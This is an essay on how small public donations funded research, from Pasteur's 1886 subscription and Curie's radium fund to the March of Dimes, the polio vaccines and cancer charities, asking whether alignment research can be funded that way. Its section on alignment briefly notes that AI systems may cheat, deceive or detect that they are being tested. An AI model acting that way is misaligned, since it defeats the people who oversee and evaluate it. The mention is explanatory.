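# Small-Donor Movements That Funded Scientific Research, and Whether AI Alignment Can Follow Them

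## What small-donor research funding is and why alignment tests it

Small-donor research funding is money for scientific research raised through many gifts from the public, each too small to influence the recipient alone. The American campaign that paid for the polio vaccines is the best-known success, but the practice is older. In March 1886 the French Academy of Sciences opened an appeal to build Louis Pasteur a centre for treating rabies, and more than 100,000 subscribers gave an average of about 25 francs. According to the Institut Pasteur's history of the appeal, a policeman gave one franc and a postman gave half a franc.

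Most research money comes from sources other than small donors. Governments fund research from compulsory taxes, and officials and their scientific advisers decide who gets the money. Companies pay for research when they expect to sell the results. A major donor is a person or foundation whose single gift can change what a recipient does. Major donors can bargain, so one who offers a laboratory a tenth of its budget can ask for a particular project. Someone who gives 20 dollars can only decide whether to give again, so small donors rely heavily on the organisation that collects their money. If that organisation also decides which research to fund, it is a research charity.

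### Why anyone pays

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. Published research comes close to this. Suppose a million people would each gain $100 from a research programme costing $50 million, and that the benefit is proportional to the money spent. Together they would gain $100 million. But one person's $50 funds only a millionth of the programme, which brings her a millionth of her $100, or a hundredth of a cent. She is better off keeping her $50 whatever the others do. The same is true for everyone else, so nobody gives and the programme gets nothing.

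A patent lets a discoverer earn money from a discovery by charging its users. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered the radioactive element radium in 1898 but declined to patent it or its medical uses. Kauffman (2011), in *Marie Curie's Relations with the United States*, quotes Marie calling the money they gave up "a fortune which we have sacrificed", and she granted that it could have built a proper institute. By 1920 she could not afford a gram of radium, which cost more than $100,000.

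People do give. The arithmetic above assumes that a donor cares only about how much research gets done, no matter who pays. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review of the economics, lists other motives: the "warm glow" of giving, the wish for respect or for a chance to display wealth, and the shame of refusing. In economists' notation, a pure altruist's satisfaction depends on her own consumption *x* and the total raised *G*. A donor whose satisfaction also depends on her own gift *g* has a reason to give that other people's gifts cannot satisfy.

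Fundraisers can influence these motives, within limits. Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2022), in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, combined 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies. They found the best evidence for presenting individual beneficiaries, making gifts visible to others, describing what a gift achieves, and offering tax relief. The average effect was small, a correlation of 0.08, and they were not certain of that figure. The Pasteur appeal had most of these features. It had an individual beneficiary in Joseph Meister, the nine-year-old whom Pasteur had treated in July 1885 after a rabid dog bit him, and the government's official journal printed the subscribers' names. People also trusted its organiser, the Academy of Sciences. Trust matters more in research than in most charity because few donors can judge a laboratory's work.

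Hardly any of these motives requires the research to succeed. The donor feels the glow on the day she gives, and a child's photograph is just as moving when the research programme is weak. The motives that get round the public-good problem therefore do little to ensure the money is spent well.

Another difficulty is crowding out, in which private giving falls because a government or another large funder contributes money. If donors cared only about the total, each dollar from the state would displace a dollar of gifts. In the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), de Wit and Bekkers found that an extra dollar of government support went with 64 cents less private giving in experiments, but 6 cents more in data from outside the laboratory. The second figure is probably the better guide for a fundraiser, because laboratory subjects see exactly what the "government"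 has contributed and real donors seldom do. IZA World of Labor reviews a study of 19 countries in which public spending and private giving rose together, more strongly in research than in many other fields. It also reviews a more worrying study of the 1986 American tax reform, which found that when giving became more expensive, donors cut back more on charities that seemed to have plenty of money from other sources.

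### The Pasteur subscription and the gram of radium

Galvez-Behar (2022), in *Le financement des débuts de l'Institut Pasteur*, worked through the institute's archives and found that the subscription to the Paris appeal was much more mixed than the popular movement people remember. Parliament gave 200,000 francs, and the Rothschild bank, the Banque de France and the lender Crédit foncier gave 40,000 each. Madame Boucicaut, owner of the Bon Marché department store, gave 250,000 francs according to the archives, though Dautry and Coudon (2011), in *Le financement associatif et/ou caritatif de la recherche*, repeat a story in which she writes Pasteur a cheque for a million and both of them weep.

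| Source of the money, 1886–1891 | Francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 46 main French subscribers, including Parliament | 907,500 | 36% |
| Other French subscribers (estimate) | 876,452 | 35% |
| Departmental and town councils | 412,040 | 16% |
| Subscribers abroad | 335,555 | 13% |
| Total | 2,531,548 | 100% |

Galvez-Behar calculated the second row by subtracting the others from the total, so it includes everyone outside the top 46, some of whom were well off. If most of the 100,000 subscribers belong there, they gave roughly 10 francs each, and ordinary people supplied something like a third of the money. Large gifts do not seem to have discouraged them. Parliament voted its contribution in May 1886, and the total rose from 500,000 francs in April to 1.7 million in early November. The appeal had raised 1.8 million francs by the end of 1886, but giving later fell to only about 11,000 francs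 in 1890.

The subscribers had answered a call for a rabies vaccination centre. Pasteur drew up articles of association that added teaching and research into infectious diseases, and the new building housed four research laboratories beside the rabies service. The subscription matters to the history of science because of this broader purpose, which no subscriber voted on. A committee of academicians and bankers supervised the money. According to the Institut Pasteur, marble busts of six major donors surrounded the podium at the opening in November 1888. Two were of women, Boucicaut and Cécile Furtado-Heine. Women had supplied 80 per cent of the money from large individual gifts, but none of them gained a place in the institute's governance.

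Marie Mattingly Meloney, editor of the American women's magazine *The Delineator*, interviewed Marie Curie in May 1920 and learned that Curie had no radium for research because doctors were using her institute's only gram to treat cancer. According to Distillations' *Marie Curie, Marie Meloney, and the Significance of a Gram of Radium*, Meloney first asked the wives of ten wealthy businessmen for $10,000 each, and all ten refused. She then appealed to American women more widely, and housewives went door to door collecting a dollar or two at a time. The fund reached $156,413, and in May 1921 its committee bought a gram of radium from a Pittsburgh company for $100,000.

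Some of that money still came from the rich. *Madame Curie's Forgotten Visit to Bryn Mawr* (Kelly-Bowditch, 2019) reports that M. Carey Thomas, who ran the Philadelphia committee, asked every student at Bryn Mawr College for $1 and also solicited wealthy Philadelphians. Her committee raised $7,489.74 against a target of $5,000.

*The Delineator* told donors to the radium fund that a single gram might let Curie bring science to the point where cancer "to a very large extent may be eliminated". She tried to temper this, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Curing Cancer with a Single Gram of Radium* (2021), but an account of how her research might help physicians made a poor headline. *The New York Times* announced on its front page that she planned to end all cancers, then retracted the claim the next day. Curie wanted the gram for her own research. In 1934 it helped her daughter Irène and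 son-in-law Frédéric Joliot discover that stable atoms could be made radioactive, which won them a Nobel Prize. The donations led to valuable science, though probably few of the women who gave had this discovery in mind.

The radium was a single purchase, so the campaign was over once the fund had met the price. Nobody seems to have planned properly for the surplus of $56,413.54. It went into a trust, passed to Irène after her mother's death, and became the subject of a court case before the American Association of University Women (AAUW) could use it for a fellowship, which began in 1963. When Curie wanted another gram for an institute in Warsaw, Meloney had to raise the money again. Issues in Science and Technology's *Marie Curie Visits the National Academy of Sciences Building* (2024) puts that second gift, in 1929, at $50,000. (Kauffman prints $500,000, which does not fit his own remark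 that the price had halved since 1921.) Curie needed other funding for the running costs of the Paris laboratory. She and her colleagues set up a foundation in 1920 and spent the decade lobbying governments, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The Radium Institute (1919-1934)*.

The Institut Pasteur secured sustained funding slowly, and by means other than the 1886 subscription. In 1894 the newspaper *Le Figaro* raised a million francs from its readers, in another surge of donations, so that the institute could produce serum against diphtheria. Sustained funding came in 1907, when the financier Daniel Iffla-Osiris left the institute 36 million francs, about fourteen times the whole original subscription, which gave it an endowment. Later, Dautry and Coudon write, the institute began soliciting hundreds of thousands of loyal donors by post and offering them automatic bank payments,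 because these were steadier and cheaper to collect. Donations that recur without a new appeal are called regular giving.

Institut Pasteur's current accounts give an idea of what a mature income from donors looks like. According to its *Repères 2024* (2026), the institute took in €396.9 million in 2024, including €135.6 million from public generosity and €134.5 million from public bodies. Bequests, together with lifetime transfers of property and life insurance, brought in €61.8 million, and ordinary gifts brought in €25.4 million. The institute spent €12 of every €100 it collected from the public on fundraising. It passes restricted gifts, which may be spent only on a named purpose, to researchers in the year they arrive and spreads the rest across its work. The director general, advised by a scientific council, proposes the strategy, and a board rules on it and votes on the budget.

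### What alignment research is

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, and the resulting system works, but its developers only partly understand it. Training favours whatever earns the score, which may differ from what the developers had in mind. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some researchers look inside trained systems to work out which internal patterns produce which behaviour. Others build tests that give a system the chance to cheat or deceive, alter the training so that it does so less often, or devise ways for people to supervise work they could not check unaided. Many in the field fear that very capable systems pursuing goals nobody chose could do enormous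 harm, and that people might be unable to stop them.

Much of the money for alignment research goes to salaries, for people whom AI companies also want to hire and can usually pay more. Experiments need computing time on specialised chips, which costs more for larger systems. Anyone can download some AI systems, but access to the strongest is harder to buy, because companies keep their inner workings private and outsiders study them on whatever terms the company allows. Results are difficult to judge, even for specialists, because alignment research has no equivalent to counting the children who fall ill in a vaccine trial. A system that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested, a technique that works on this year's systems may fail on next year's, and complete success would mean that a disaster did not happen.

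This makes alignment an awkward cause to raise money for. Meloney could name an object and its price, and Pasteur's supporters could point to a boy who had survived. Alignment research also looks like a nearly pure public good, since protection from a dangerous system would cover people who had paid nothing towards it. Companies have a commercial reason to fund some of the work, because customers want systems that follow instructions. They have less reason to fund work that benefits people other than their customers, and this is where donations might add most. But people may well assume that AI companies and rich foundations, which already fund much of the field, are taking care of the problem, and crowding out is most plausible when potential donors believe this.

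Whether an earlier movement can serve as a model depends on how it turned concern into lasting income after newspaper coverage faded, who set its priorities, and to whom the people spending the money answered. Priorities may be set by a scientific committee, which is a panel of researchers who judge proposals, or by patients, parents or donors with the final say over spending, an arrangement known as lay control. Pasteur's subscribers could find their names in the official journal, and Meloney's could go to see Curie on her tour, but neither group had any further control over the laboratory's work.

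## The March of Dimes and the polio vaccines

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the polio vaccines, had no bequest like the financier's fortune that made the Institut Pasteur secure. It started in 1938 with little money, and Mawdsley (2008), in *Polio and Prejudice*, found that it ended most years nearly broke or in deficit. Every January it had to ask the whole country for money again. The amount it raised each year fell only twice between 1938 and 1954.

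The polio virus enters through the mouth and usually causes no noticeable illness. In a small share of cases it attacks the nerves and paralyses the limbs or the muscles used for breathing. It struck young children most often, and epidemics came in summer. They hit well-off families hardest, so the people who could give the most money also had the most reason to fear the disease. Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that where hygiene was poor, almost every baby met the virus while still protected by the mother's antibodies, whereas children in cleaner homes met it later, without that protection.

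### From birthday dances to dimes

Franklin D. Roosevelt caught polio in 1921, at 39, and never walked unaided again. In 1926 he bought a run-down spa at Warm Springs, Georgia, as a treatment centre, and the next year he and his law partner Basil O'Connor set up a charity to support it. They first asked Democratic Party supporters for donations. Once Roosevelt was President, a publicist suggested that Democrats hold dances across the country on his birthday, under the slogan "dance so that others may walk". The first four years of these President's Birthday Balls, from 1934, raised $3,364,217. According to O'Connor's accounts, in Utah Digital Newspapers' *American People Contribute 30 Million Dollars To Fund*, about half stayed in the counties for local patients, $1.47 million went to Warm Springs, and $241,000, or 7 per cent, went to research.

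Tying a charity to President Roosevelt's birthday was awkward for anyone who disliked him, so in January 1938 he and O'Connor founded the National Foundation as a separate, non-partisan body. That month the comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to post dimes, ten-cent coins, to the White House. He called it the March of Dimes, a pun on the newsreel *The March of Time*. Waxman (2018), in *The Inspiring Depression-Era Story of How the 'March of Dimes' Got Its Name*, quotes his calculation that a million people sending one dime each would make $100,000. By the end of the month 2,680,000 dimes had arrived, worth $268,000, or about 15 per cent of what the first campaign raised.

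Some envelopes held quarters "and even dollar bills," Roosevelt said in a speech reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *People Mailed Dimes 'By The Truck Load' to FDR's White House*. Coin collections leave no list of donors, so any figure for the average gift is a guess. The foundation's 1954 income, its highest up to then, was equivalent to 41 cents per person across the whole population of about 163 million, or roughly $5 each in 2026 money.

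O'Connor ran the foundation unpaid for more than thirty years. He set up two separate organisations in each county. One was the chapter, which worked all year. Its volunteers elected a committee, took advice from local doctors and nurses, and paid polio patients' bills. The other was a different group of volunteers that formed each January to collect money, followed a manual from headquarters in New York, and disbanded when the campaign ended. Half of what a county raised went back to its chapter, and headquarters kept the rest. The number of chapters grew from 646 in 1939 to 3,090 in 1954.

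### What made people give again

Mawdsley's figures for the annual campaign can be set beside the number of polio cases that doctors reported.

| Year | Raised ($ million) | Reported polio cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.8 | 1,705 |
| 1939 | 1.3 | 7,343 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 9,826 |
| 1941 | 3.0 | 9,086 |
| 1942 | 5.0 | 4,033 |
| 1943 | 6.5 | 12,450 |
| 1944 | 12.2 | 19,029 |
| 1945 | 18.9 | 13,619 |
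| 1946 | 16.0 | 25,698 |
| 1947 | 18.0 | 10,827 |
| 1948 | 21.6 | 27,726 |
| 1949 | 25.7 | 42,033 |
| 1950 | 30.8 | 33,303 |
| 1951 | 41.0 | 28,395 |
| 1952 | 41.4 | 57,628 |
| 1953 | 51.5 | 35,000 |
| 1954 | 55.0 | 38,476 |

The last figure leaves out an extra appeal that summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The March of Dimes campaign for a polio vaccine offers a model* puts the full 1954 total at $66.9 million.

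Fear of polio helped the campaign raise money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in a 1952 survey, Americans feared only nuclear attack more than polio. The campaign took place in January, so people gave with the previous summer in mind, but income also rose after summers with fewer cases. It rose in January 1943, after a year with only 4,033 cases, and in January 1948, after cases had fallen by more than half.

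Changes in how the foundation collected left a clearer mark. Cinema audiences gave nearly $8 million in 1945, over 40 per cent of the total. After Roosevelt died that April the cinema owners abandoned the collection, and the next campaign brought in $2.9 million less. The foundation had to find other ways of reaching people. In 1946 it launched its first official poster child, six-year-old Donald Anderson, shown bandaged in a hospital bed and then walking, under the words "Your dimes did this for me!" In January 1950 some 2,300 women in Phoenix, Arizona, called at every house with its porch light on and collected $44,890 in an hour, nearly $20 each. The foundation took this Mothers' March nationwide in 1951. Income rose by a third that year, the largest rise since the war, although the previous summer had been milder than the one before it. (The $250 million with which PBS credits the Mothers'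 Marches in the early 1950s cannot be right, since the whole foundation raised less than that from 1951 to 1954.)

The porch light let neighbours see who was giving, and a household that left its light off could feel shame, which economists list among the motives for charity. The poster linked one child's face to a specific result.

Donors also had a stronger selfish reason to give than Pasteur's subscribers or Curie's American supporters. Polio treatment could cost more than a family could pay, and few Americans had health insurance. Mawdsley describes a gift to the March of Dimes as an inexpensive form of polio insurance. It wasn't strictly insurance, because the chapter helped patients whether or not their parents had given, but people could see the money going to families they knew. By 1950 four patients in five needed and received help, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *30 Men Women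 Children Stricken With Polio During 1950*, a campaign article. The campaign later told donors, in a chart in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Your March of Dimes Money*, that money spent on patients "comes back to you".

The foundation was slower to make this appeal to black Americans. Officials had thought of them as poor prospects for donations but had hardly asked them to give. The foundation's pledge covered everyone regardless of "race, creed, or color", but the national poster child was white every year from 1946 to 1954. Charles Bynum, hired in 1944 to lead the foundation's work with black communities, asked in 1946 for a second poster with a black child. He argued that people would not believe the pledge without seeing it kept. The publications committee refused, saying a separate poster would suggest two campaigns. Volunteers around Chicago and Detroit had already made their own posters.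 O'Connor, short of money after the loss of the cinemas, eventually ordered 3,000 copies of the Chicago poster, and by 1950 the print run was 50,000. Mawdsley calls the posters a boon to the campaign.

### Patient care and research

By the end of 1950 the foundation had spent more than $94 million on patient care, about 58 per cent of everything its campaigns had raised since 1938. It spent almost two-thirds of that sum in the epidemic years 1948 to 1950. The cost left 873 chapters out of money by mid-October 1950, and headquarters sent them more than $7.5 million, according to a campaign article in Utah Digital Newspapers. Some of the half of donations that counties had sent to headquarters in New York therefore went back to pay hospital bills.

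Potus Geeks' *Presidents and Pandemics*, a history blog, puts spending on patients at $233 million between 1938 and the approval of the vaccine in 1955. The blog is a weak source, but its figure fits the trend to 1950. That is 64 per cent of the campaigns' income up to 1954, a slight overestimate because the figure includes some spending from 1955. The rest had to cover research, the training of nurses and therapists, public education, stocks of emergency equipment and running the organisation. The accounts don't support Waxman's claim that the first dimes went directly to the research behind the vaccines. Neither does Roosevelt's statement on the new foundation, held by the National Archives, in which he named helping people already disabled by polio to earn a living as one of the chief aims.

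Even a small share of this income was a lot of money for science. Mawdsley reports that the foundation spent more than ten times as much on polio research as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. By 1944, six years after it was founded, the foundation had made 298 grants to 74 institutions.

The split suggests that most donors gave to protect their families and help their neighbours, and that funding research was secondary. Some surely gave in the hope of a vaccine, since the campaign promised victory over the disease. But patient care gave the foundation results to show donors every year during the decade and a half before there was a vaccine. A charity that funded only research would have had to ask for money every January for twelve or fifteen years on the promise of a vaccine alone.

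### From the failed vaccines to Salk and Sabin

The first attempts at a vaccine had gone badly. In 1935 Maurice Brodie in New York, with money from the Birthday Balls, tested a vaccine made from virus killed with formaldehyde, and John Kolmer in Philadelphia tested one made from weakened live virus. Doctors gave both to thousands of children. The makers withdrew them after evidence soon emerged that at least one had caused paralysis. Meier writes that polio researchers still had the episode very much in mind twenty years later.

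Thomas Rivers, a virologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, had criticized those vaccines. He became chairman of the new foundation's scientific committee, and under him the foundation mainly funded research on basic questions, such as how the virus entered the body and where it multiplied. O'Connor, a lawyer, let scientists judge the proposals but stayed closely involved with the grants. When the virologist Albert Sabin wrote in October 1939 to ask for an application form, O'Connor replied himself and passed the letter to Paul de Kruif, a popular writer on medicine who helped run the research programme. *The Albert B. Sabin Digitization Project* (University of Cincinnati Libraries, 2011) describes the exchange. De Kruif was surprised, because he had concluded from a recent paper that Sabin had given up polio research. Sabin got $7,000 in January 1940 and by August was asking for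 $2,000 more to buy monkeys.

The need for monkeys slowed polio research. Researchers could grow the virus reliably only in nerve tissue, and they needed live animals for nearly every test. They also didn't know how many types of poliovirus existed. Infection with one type doesn't protect a person against the others, so a vaccine that missed a common type would fail unpredictably from one epidemic to the next.

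Harry Weaver, the foundation's director of research from 1946 to 1953, therefore commissioned a programme to classify the virus. A laboratory would infect monkeys with a known strain, let them recover, and then expose them to an unknown one. If they fell ill, the second strain belonged to a different type. The work was slow, used up thousands of animals and held little appeal for established scientists. Four university laboratories took it on, one of them run by Jonas Salk, a young virologist at the University of Pittsburgh. By 1951 they had shown that the virus had three types. Probably none of the four would have chosen this project for its own sake, but no vaccine could have progressed far without it.

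Weaver also had to persuade universities to take the money. Some of his grants exceeded the rest of a medical school's spending, and the school then needed more buildings, secretaries and electricity. According to *The Cost of Slashing Indirect Costs of Research*, he introduced the idea of paying for such "indirect costs" in 1950. Federal agencies later adopted the practice.

In 1949, John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins grew poliovirus in non-nerve tissue in a Boston laboratory that the foundation supported. Their method made it possible to produce the virus in quantity, and it won them a Nobel Prize in 1954. Salk adopted it quickly. His laboratory had a major private donor as well as the small donations. The Sarah Scaife Foundation gave him $35,000 in 1948 to equip it and another grant two years later, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

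Salk and Sabin disagreed about what kind of vaccine to make. Salk used formaldehyde to kill the virus while leaving enough of its structure for the body to recognise. A properly killed virus cannot infect anyone, but the immunity it produced might be too weak or too brief. Sabin wanted a live virus, weakened by growing it for many generations in the laboratory. It would multiply in the body as a natural infection does, and should give stronger and longer protection. Children could swallow it instead of having an injection. But the weakened virus might mutate back into one that paralyses. Most senior virologists leaned towards Sabin's approach.

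The foundation funded both Salk's and Sabin's work. Sabin received around $1.5 million between 1952 and 1961, so O'Connor never relied entirely on one researcher. But Salk's methods were older and faster. PBS's *The day polio began losing its grip on America* describes him campaigning relentlessly from early 1953 for a national trial, when Sabin's vaccine was still years from general use. That year the foundation's committee on immunisation, on which Sabin sat, was divided over whether to go ahead. O'Connor's staff set up a smaller advisory committee, again under Rivers but without Sabin, and it approved the trial.

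### The 1954 field trial

The trial had to be enormous because polio was rare. Meier works through an example in which 50 in 100,000 unvaccinated children catch polio in a season and the vaccine prevents half the cases. With 40,000 children in each group, the expected counts are 20 cases among the unvaccinated and 10 among the vaccinated. The difference between two such counts typically varies by chance by about the square root of their sum, here about 5.5, so a gap of 10 would only be suggestive. With 100,000 in each group, the expected counts are 50 and 25, and the gap is nearly three times the typical chance variation. The planners wanted many more children than that in case the trial areas had few polio cases in the summer of 1954.

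The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-grade pupils whose parents agreed and compare them with all the first- and third-graders in the same schools. Some state and local health departments objected. A doctor unsure whether a feverish child had polio would ask whether the child had been vaccinated, and the answer might sway the diagnosis. Parents who volunteered their children also differed from parents who didn't. The departments would take part only if children were randomly assigned to get vaccine or salt water, with neither families nor doctors knowing which. Salk opposed this (Crawford, 2019), and others doubted that parents would accept a placebo. About half the areas ended up using each design. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had once taught Salk, ran the evaluation.

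About 1.83 million children took part, and 420,000 of them received the full course of vaccine. The paralytic cases are the most important of the results Meier reports.

| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: salt water | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: no injections* | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Other areas: vaccine | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
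| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |
| Other areas: second grade, no injections | 123,605 | 43 | 35 |

*Includes 8,577 children who had only one or two injections of salt water.

In the placebo areas, the vaccine cut paralytic polio by 71 per cent. In the areas that used first- and third-graders as controls, the estimate was 62 per cent, largely because of who volunteered. Volunteers were better off than the children who stayed out, and so more vulnerable to polio. Among volunteers given salt water, the rate was 57 per 100,000, against 36 among children who stayed out. The first- and third-graders included both groups, so comparing vaccinated volunteers with them made the vaccine look less effective than it was. The foundation later advertised protection of 80 to 90 per cent, probably a higher figure because laboratory tests failed to confirm polio in some of the children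 diagnosed with paralytic cases.

The trial directly cost more than $5 million, and only the foundation had the money and organisation to run it at short notice. Its volunteers knew the schools and the parents. American Heritage's *Miracle Workers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans had heard of the trial than knew the President's full name. It is less clear whether sixteen years of giving dimes made parents willing to enrol their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer says it did, but a doctor who took part as a third-grader gave Distillations a simpler reason, that he and his parents were "petrified of getting polio".

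### Whether O'Connor's urgency changed the science

O'Connor wanted a vaccine soon, and the decision to test Salk's in 1954 was partly his. A committee of virologists on its own would probably have waited. O'Connor also ordered $9 million worth of vaccine from manufacturers before Francis had results, so that vaccinations could start at once if it worked.

The foundation's publicity had already affected the design of its experiments. In the early 1950s, its researchers injected more than 55,000 healthy children to test whether gamma globulin, a part of the blood that carries antibodies, gave temporary protection against polio. Mawdsley (2017), in *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio*, found that the advertising drew more families than the researchers could manage, and that the researchers struggled to keep control of the experiment and later concealed how serious the problems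 had been.

The effect was more mixed with Salk's vaccine. The foundation first accepted the weaker trial design, and outsiders pressed it to adopt the stronger one. But it then paid for a rigorous test that might have shown the whole country that its own vaccine didn't work.

Haste did more harm in manufacturing. Formaldehyde kills virus gradually. If it destroys the same fraction of the surviving particles every hour, the number left after *t* hours is *N*₀e^(−*kt*), where *N*₀ is the starting number and *k* is the rate of killing. Salk measured the first part of this curve and extended it to the point where even a large batch should contain no live virus. But the formula holds only if the last particles die as readily as the first, and clumps of virus can shield the particles inside them. Sven Gard, a Swedish virologist, presented evidence that the procedure did not work reliably. According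 to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Salk did not make the changes Gard proposed.

Francis announced his results on 12 April 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that 164 people were severely paralysed and 10 died. It also describes a report, which stayed confidential, linking 37 cases to a second manufacturer, Wyeth. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of the vaccine scientist Paul Offit's book, Treanor (2006) lists several causes, including inadequate testing and an inactivation process that the makers did not fully understand.

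However, if the foundation had waited for Sabin's vaccine, which the government did not license until 1962, many tens of thousands more people would probably have been paralysed. Doctors reported an average of 38,600 polio cases a year from 1950 to 1954, and about half of diagnosed cases were paralytic. By 1957 incidence had fallen by 90 per cent, according to the National Archives' *The dimes that saved lives* (2011). So O'Connor was right to hurry the trial. The separate decision to license Salk's vaccine in a day, with Gard's objection unanswered, was a bad one. The inactivation process could have been improved without waiting for Sabin's vaccine.

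The dispute over the two vaccines also ended without a clear winner. Sabin ran his largest trials in the Soviet Union because so many American children had already received Salk's vaccine. His oral vaccine replaced Salk's in the United States during the 1960s. It was cheap and easy to give, but in rare cases the weakened virus reverted to a harmful form and caused paralysis, and American doctors later went back to a killed-virus vaccine.

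### Who could hold the foundation to account

Donors' main power was to refuse to give the following January. Members of a chapter elected its committee, though Mawdsley found that the committees consisted mostly of white professionals. Neither donors nor chapters had a say in research, including the choice between killed-virus and live-virus vaccines. Rivers and his colleagues judged the science, and O'Connor and a board of trustees that included the president of IBM governed the foundation. This arrangement left researchers free to do unglamorous work such as the typing programme. It also meant that Sabin and others who objected to the pace were objecting to the organisation that paid for their laboratories.

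After the Cutter failure, the federal government halted vaccination and tightened the rules for manufacturers, and injured families sued Cutter. The foundation had designed and promoted the vaccine programme but had no legal duty to inspect factories. Accounts differ on how much trust the public lost. The Philadelphia Inquirer stresses that vaccination resumed and public confidence held. Meier, writing much closer to the time, thought the interruption had broken the vaccination campaign's momentum, so polio disappeared more slowly.

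Critics also objected to the foundation's size. According to PBS, by 1954 it received nearly half of all the money Americans gave to health charities. Polio caused about 6 per cent of deaths among children aged five to nine. Cancer killed three times as many children, and tuberculosis and heart disease were also larger threats. By these figures, donations for polio were far out of proportion to the harm it did.

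Polio mostly disabled people rather than killing them, so deaths are an incomplete measure of its harm. Research money can also do more against a smaller problem that is nearly solved than against a larger one that isn't, and by 1950 polio was close to being solved while cancer was nowhere near. Donors in 1940 could not have known this. They gave because the President used a wheelchair, the disease was frightening and the campaign was very good. They didn't weigh polio's scientific prospects, so it was partly luck that their money went to a problem researchers could solve.

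O'Connor opposed federal spending on polio research as a threat to voluntary effort, and he had some reason to fear that it would crowd out private giving. For a while his foundation hardly needed federal help. In 1953 it spent 25 times as much on polio, including patient care, as the NIH did, by Philanthropy Roundtable's count. But it needed more help to supply the whole country with vaccine. From 1955 to 1957, public agencies distributed more than seven times as much vaccine as the foundation did.

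### After the vaccine

Arizona State University's *The March of Dimes Foundation* reports that donations for polio fell after the vaccines arrived, leaving local chapters short of money. People already paralysed still needed braces, therapy and sometimes a machine to breathe, so donations should have continued for years if sympathy for them had been the main motive. The decline suggests that donors had been more worried that their own children might catch polio.

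The foundation had 3,100 chapters and perhaps the best fundraising organisation in the country, and other disease charities were copying its methods. The sociologist David Sills had just published a study of its volunteers, and Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* summarises the problem he raised as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. O'Connor had been preparing an answer for five years. On 22 July 1958 he announced that the foundation would turn to birth defects. According to the March of Dimes's own history, it chose the new cause through careful study and "rigorous public opinion polls". The public had never influenced the research agenda so directly, and it did so as a market, by answering questions about what it would support.

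The March of Dimes could still put children on its posters when it raised money for birth defects, but the appeal was harder to make because birth defects have many causes and no single discovery could end them. The campaign relied on its record instead. An editorial for the "New March of Dimes", in Utah Digital Newspapers' *A Means to an End*, asked who could doubt that the organisation behind the Salk vaccine would do the same for birth defects. The organisation did fund useful work, including Robert Guthrie's blood test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that doctors can treat if they find it soon after birth.

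Small donations to the foundation never returned to their earlier scale. In 1970 it began holding sponsored walks, which became its best-known fundraiser and brought in more than $2 billion over about four decades, or a little under $50 million a year. The foundation had raised more than that yearly average in cash in 1954, when a dollar bought several times as much.

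## Cancer charities in the United States and Britain

No discovery has controlled cancer as vaccines controlled polio, so cancer charities have never needed a new cause, but they have had to keep raising money for decades without a cure to announce. American campaigners kept research funded mainly by persuading Congress to pay for it. British charities built up an income from monthly gifts, wills, shops and sponsored events, and the largest now spends more than £400 million a year on research.

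### How Mary Lasker remade the American Cancer Society

In 1943 Mary Lasker watched her family's cook die of uterine cancer, which doctors then considered incurable. Lasker was a New York philanthropist whose husband, Albert, had made a fortune in advertising. She visited the American Society for the Control of Cancer and found that its budget was $102,000. The Lasker Foundation's *Catalyst for the National Cancer Act* records her angry remark that a toothpaste campaign attracted more money. The March of Dimes was bringing in about $15 million for polio, which affected far fewer people.

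Newspapers and radio hardly mentioned cancer, but Lasker persuaded an editor at *Reader's Digest* to write about it. The articles ran with appeals for the society and raised $120,000, more than its annual budget, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lasker, Mary (1900–1994)*. The society spent the money on materials for its first large fundraising drive, in 1945. Lasker offered to pay for professional fundraisers if the society would put a quarter of the proceeds into research, which it had never funded. When asked in Columbia University's oral history *Mary Lasker* who she had thought would run the research, she replied that there were interested doctors on the board, and "we'll deal with that when we get the money".

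Physicians had dominated the board until the Laskers and Albert's business allies took it over, renamed the charity the American Cancer Society in 1944 and ran it like a company, with modern advertising. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the society raised $14 million in 1948 and gave a quarter of that to research. The total was about ten cents for every American, and two-thirds of what the March of Dimes raised that year. The society has kept a quarter as its minimum share for research ever since, according to *A Tribute to Mary Woodard Lasker*.

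This was a form of lay control, but those in charge were wealthy business people Lasker knew, and neither patients nor ten-cent donors had chosen them.

### Donated money and federal money

The society's research grants came to about $3.5 million in 1948. Its new leaders also lobbied Congress to spend more through the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research. The table shows the NCI's budget and how much the society would have had to raise to match it with a quarter of its income.

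| Federal budget year | NCI budget | Donations needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | $1.75 million | $7 million |
| 1947 | $14 million | $56 million |
| 1961 | $110 million | $440 million |
| Three years under the 1971 Act, average | $530 million | $2.1 billion |

The society could perhaps have matched the 1946 budget, but it could not have matched later ones. Even the March of Dimes raised only $66.9 million in its best year. Congress's increase for 1947 was more than three times what the society spent on research in 1948, so if lobbying caused even a third of that increase, it did as much for cancer research as a year of the society's grants.

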